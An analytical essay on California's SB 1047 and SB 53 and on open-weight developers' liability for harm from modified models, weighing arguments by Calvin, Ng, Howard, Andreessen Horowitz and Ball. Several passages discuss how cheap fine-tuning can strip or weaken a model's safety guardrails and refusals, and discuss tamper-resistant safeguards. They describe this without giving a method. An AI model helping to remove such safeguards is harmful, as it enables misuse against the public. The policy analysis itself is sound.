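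SB 53 also dropped both the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and the duty to take reasonable care over derivatives. For open weights, those omissions matter more than the change in thresholds. If Meta and a startup with little revenue each published the same model above 10^26 FLOP, Meta would have to do more paperwork, but SB 53 would not require either company to withhold it.

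## A developer's responsibility for harm done with modified models

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a covered model to plan for how other people might modify it. Critics thought this would make the developer liable for harm caused by anyone who downloaded the model. The bill's August text imposed much less liability than that, though it left many questions to the courts.

### From testing to a lawsuit

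The duty began before training. Under the text in AGORA, the tests in the developer's protocol had to address later modifications and the possibility that someone could use the model to build another dangerous one. The developer therefore could not test only the finished version that customers would see.

A developer could also take reasonable care over its safeguards and still be barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. For instance, Meta might install the best guardrail anyone knew how to build and still have to withhold the weights because that guardrail was too fragile.

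If a developer broke these rules, the Attorney General could sue. A civil penalty was available only if the violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or led to its theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the market cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $150 million of compute, that comes to $15 million and $45 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and after a disaster these could have been far larger than the civil penalty.

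Under the penalty clause, a developer could have been penalized before any critical harm occurred if its release put the public in imminent danger. A court could have issued an order over a sloppy protocol that endangered nobody, but it could not have imposed a penalty. Calvin presented this limit on penalties, which Wiener added in August, as an answer to fears of premature enforcement.

### What changed in August

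Calvin said in his overview that Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. "Assurance" sounds like a promise about the result, while "care" refers to what the developer did. Labenz thought the old wording had set a higher standard than ordinary law and the new wording restored the ordinary one.

California already had a general rule of this kind. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cites section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The August text added factors, none of them conclusive, for a court to consider when applying the standard to AI: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously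 the developer had investigated the risks.

The comparison with other developers could have been awkward for Meta, since most of them would be closed companies that can watch for misuse. Ball had a similar worry about the bill's audits, because the state could require auditors to look at how people used a model, and an open-weight developer doesn't have those records.

The August amendments also clarified causation. Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. The developer of the original model would not be liable if that model didn't help and the bad actor could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would, in many cases, ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions, which lawyers call but-for causation.

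SB 1047 would not have made developers strictly liable for such harm. If Meta had tested a model thoroughly and found nothing alarming, and an attacker later discovered an ability that no reasonable test would have revealed, Meta would have had a good defense. Calvin stressed this point to 80,000 Hours, though he accepted that courts would have to work out over time how much testing was enough and how strong a guardrail had to be.

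### The Llama 7 case, premise by premise

In Calvin's hypothetical, tests reveal the danger at the start, so Meta can't later claim it was surprised. The bill would also have required Meta to keep records of the tests.

In that case, Meta's guardrail hides the dangerous ability without removing it. In the May debate on The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz called this kind of safety training "a thin veneer". He cited research by FAR AI, which found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intended it to.

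The third premise is that removing the guardrail is cheap and that Meta can foresee this. Foreseeability matters because negligence law generally holds people responsible for harms they could have foreseen. The final premise is that someone uses the restored ability to cause a catastrophe, which connects Meta's decision to publish the model with the damage.

If all four premises hold, Meta probably broke the law when it published the model, because it knew about the danger and knew the guardrail wouldn't last. Calvin chose an easy case, though. A real dispute would more likely involve an ambiguous test result or a guardrail that had seemed fairly strong at the time.

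If another company had already published a model with the same skill, the attacker would have had an equally good alternative. On Calvin's reasoning, Meta should not be liable for the attack in that case, since Llama 7 added nothing. This would have had an odd effect on incentives, because the first company to publish a dangerous ability would take most of the legal risk and later ones much less. Lawyers would also have argued at length about what counts as equally good, for example whether a model that needed a month of extra work would qualify.

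In a different version, Llama 7 has no such ability when Meta publishes it, and a fine-tuner adds one. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, described a version of Qwen 2, a Chinese model, whose answers about Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs changed completely after fine-tuning that took about 0.03 percent of the original's training time. Howard objected that the bill, which then had its 25 percent rule, would hold the original developer responsible for the new behavior.

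Under the August text, someone who fine-tuned Llama 7 cheaply would still have faced only criminal law and ordinary lawsuits, but Meta would have had two possible defenses. It could have argued that Llama 7 did not materially enable the harm because a much weaker model would have learned the skill just as well. It could also have shown that its tests covered plausible kinds of fine-tuning and found no serious danger. Both defenses would have been weak if only a model as capable as Llama 7 could have learned the skill and experts had warned Meta about it.

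### Andrew Ng's motors and blenders

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that the bill regulated a technology rather than its applications. In his public letter *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he compared an AI model to an electric motor, a technology whose applications include blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs. He argued that regulators can check whether a blender is safe, but not by examining its motor. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful.

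Ng's motor example fits strict liability much better than it fits the August text, which he had not seen. The motor is also an imperfect comparison for Llama 7, because testing shows that Llama 7 has a specific dangerous skill before anyone builds a product with it. Ng's more serious point was that there was no known way to stop people from fine-tuning away an open model's safety training.

Calvin responded to this type of argument, though he didn't mention Ng in either Cognitive Revolution debate. Rodriguez asked him about suing an engine manufacturer because a driver had hit someone. Calvin replied that the manufacturer would be liable if some engine designs exploded when drivers misused them and it could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

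That is a reasonable account of product law, but it assumes a safer design is available. If Ng was right that open models had no safer design, the only safer choice was to keep the weights private. Calvin was willing to accept that for a model as dangerous as Llama 7, but Ng expected the bill to discourage open developers much more widely.

In the May debate, Calvin also drew analogies to nuclear material and biology. He said governments don't rely only on catching terrorists who use plutonium, but also place obligations on the people who enrich nuclear material. He was enthusiastic about biology but wanted some oversight of gain-of-function research, which gives organisms such as viruses new or stronger abilities.

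Ball agreed with the general framework but replied that plutonium is not a general-purpose technology that people use on their phones. He said that regulating models was "like regulating metallurgy rather than missiles". He preferred controls closer to the weapon, such as new federal rules requiring government-funded researchers to use DNA-synthesis providers that screen orders for known threats.

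Calvin also liked the DNA rules. They are a good example for Ball's argument because someone making a virus needs physical material that a supplier can refuse to provide. The Llama 7 attacker needs only software and a computer, so the comparable protection would be to repair the flaws in the infrastructure. That is worth doing anyway, but it is hard to finish before the attack if nobody yet knows about the flaws.

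Ng's other main complaint was that the bill was vague. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he asked how developers could describe, under penalty of perjury, the harms their models might cause when leading researchers didn't know. He also imagined an aggressive prosecutor persuading a jury, years later, that a developer's honest precautions had not been "reasonable".

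The August amendments removed the perjury clause and gave developers a list of factors they could cite. They did little about the prospect of a jury later judging a developer's conduct, and the new standard relied even more on the word "reasonable". Calvin admitted in the August debate on The Cognitive Revolution that the standard was vague, which he called "both a bug and a feature". In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), written after the veto, Ng still described the bill as very confusing and repeated that it should have regulated applications.

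### Howard and Andreessen Horowitz

Howard's essay is more practical than the hard line Calvin attributed to him. He prints the first ten weights of a Llama 3 model to show that the numbers do nothing by themselves. He distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving others its weights and code, from deploying it in a system that affects the world. He argues that only deployment causes harm directly, so he would regulate deployed systems, where a company can add monitoring and human oversight. He compares open models to the printing press, but he doesn't claim that anyone has a right to publish weights regardless of the danger.

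He also argued that nobody can show a general-purpose model to be safe against every modification, so requiring this before release would amount to a ban. This is a strong objection to requiring proof of safety, but a weaker one to the August text, which required reasonable care and prohibited only unreasonable risk.

Howard's alternative would work well for a company that builds a medical chatbot on Llama. But in Calvin's case, the person deploying the model is the attacker, who doesn't intend to follow the rules. Howard conceded that regulation can only define what is illegal and can't stop people from removing safeguards. Calvin said in August that Howard took the risks seriously and saw open source as the best way to fight them. Calvin doubted this would work for biological weapons, where defenders might not gain as much as attackers.

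The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went further and, according to Calvin, used a blog post to call for zero liability at the model level. In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that federal law already punished people who made biological weapons or launched large cyberattacks, and that legislators should target bad conduct instead of the technology. The firm also disputed Wiener's claim that the bill added little to existing liability, saying that contracts between software developers and their users already limited what developers owed.

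Calvin replied that a licence can only bind the people who agree to it, and that a bank hacked with the help of an open model "never signed that contract". The bill would also have voided any contract term that waived a developer's liability under it or passed that liability to users. Calvin has the better argument on waivers, because the passage the firm quoted from a California court was about purely financial losses, and an attack on the power grid would also injure people and damage property.

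Punishing attackers is necessary, but it wouldn't compensate many victims if the attacker was anonymous or couldn't pay for $500 million of damage. Andreessen Horowitz was right, though, that the bill created something new. Ordinary negligence law neither prohibited a release in advance nor let the Attorney General seek a penalty based on the cost of training.

### What Ball expected from the courts

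Ball's objections are harder to answer because he accepted that future AI might be dangerous. He pointed out that cyberattacks do billions of dollars of damage every year and that software makers rarely pay for it, which he thought had helped the industry do so well. Courts might have come to treat AI like other software, but SB 1047 would have made liability certain. Ball therefore criticized Wiener for describing liability under the bill as much narrower than under existing law.

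Calvin conceded that current law was ambiguous and that few negligence suits against software developers had succeeded. He thought this was because it is hard to prove what was reasonable, what was foreseeable and what caused the harm. He expected courts to be less cautious after a catastrophe, and pointed to the lawsuits against Purdue Pharma over the opioid crisis as a comparison. Before those cases, he said, holding a drug manufacturer liable on that scale for misuse of its products would have seemed novel.

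The opioid comparison makes it plausible, but not certain, that a court would hold an AI company liable without a new law. Calvin's concession weakens his claim that the bill mostly reminded companies of duties they already had. The reminder would have had some value, but so would the greater certainty for prosecutors.

Ball also asked how anyone would prove what a model had contributed to an attack. Investigators might learn that the attacker had used GPT-4 but not see the prompts. An ambitious prosecutor could then bring a case on incomplete facts, and one judge's view of "materially enabled" could set the standard for the whole country. Calvin replied that this is how the common law of torts works, and agreed that "it is crazy". He hoped the bill would at least make companies take more care.

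Calvin didn't really have an answer to the problem of a single bad ruling. The shortage of evidence would often have helped Meta, because the Attorney General would have had to prove the case and people running their own copies of Llama leave no records on Meta's servers. But a company deciding whether to publish a model has to consider the risk of a bad ruling even if it would probably win.

Ball's last point was that there were so many fine-tuned versions of Llama, in so many apps, that nobody could list all the possible misuses Meta might have to answer for. Calvin answered that Meta would only have to show reasonable care, not guarantee anything. The bill's high bar for critical harm also excluded most of what could go wrong in an ordinary app. Meta would still have had to choose which modifications to test, and to defend that choice if one it hadn't tested led to critical harm.

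Lowering the $10 million fine-tuning threshold, as Labenz wanted, would have relieved Meta of some of this responsibility. That would have been fairer where a business spent $1 million turning Llama into a product. It would have made little difference to the Llama 7 case, since an attacker who spends almost nothing to remove a guardrail would still be below any sensible threshold.

### Whether Meta would leave California

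Ball guessed that Meta might respond by excluding Californians from the Llama 4 licence, since it had already said it would not release the model in the European Union. Calvin told him this wouldn't be enough, because Meta is based in Menlo Park and would also have to move its headquarters out of the state. Ball immediately admitted he had been "transparently wrong about that".

Calvin described the bill as applying to companies that did business in California or had their headquarters there. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill contained no such limit, and its definition of a developer didn't mention California. Any limit would have had to come from general rules about when a state can apply its laws to a company. Either way, Meta could hardly have avoided the bill by changing a licence.

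Keeping the weights private would have been much easier than moving, but Ball thought it might cause trouble with the Federal Trade Commission. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, had warned companies against building a following with open models and then closing them. Ball said that if Llama 5 turned out to be dangerous, Meta might fear the FTC if it withheld the model and another regulator if it published it.

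### Safeguards that resist tampering

The dispute would be much easier to resolve if guardrails were hard to remove. Shortly before the August debate, Calvin's colleague Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote a paper on this problem. Labenz said the aim was to train the model so that people could not easily restore its dangerous abilities after release, and he described the work as early in development.

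Ball called such methods "very close to a silver bullet", though he said the technique seemed to make the models slightly less capable. He thought they would also make the standard of reasonable care much clearer. Under that standard, a developer would use the best available protection, and anyone who spent a lot of money defeating it would be responsible for the result. Steve Newman, the software entrepreneur who joined both debates, said progress on these methods would be the best thing to hope for from SB 1047. Calvin agreed that encouraging this research was one of the bill's main benefits, but said the methods still needed more work.

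A safeguard like this would undermine the third premise of the Llama 7 case, because removing the safeguard would no longer be cheap. It would also provide the safer design that open models lacked in Calvin's comparison with an engine manufacturer. Meta might then have been able to publish Llama 7 lawfully, if tests showed that the safeguard withstood well-funded attackers. But once one developer had a working safeguard, others would have faced a higher standard, because a court could ask why they had published similar models without it.
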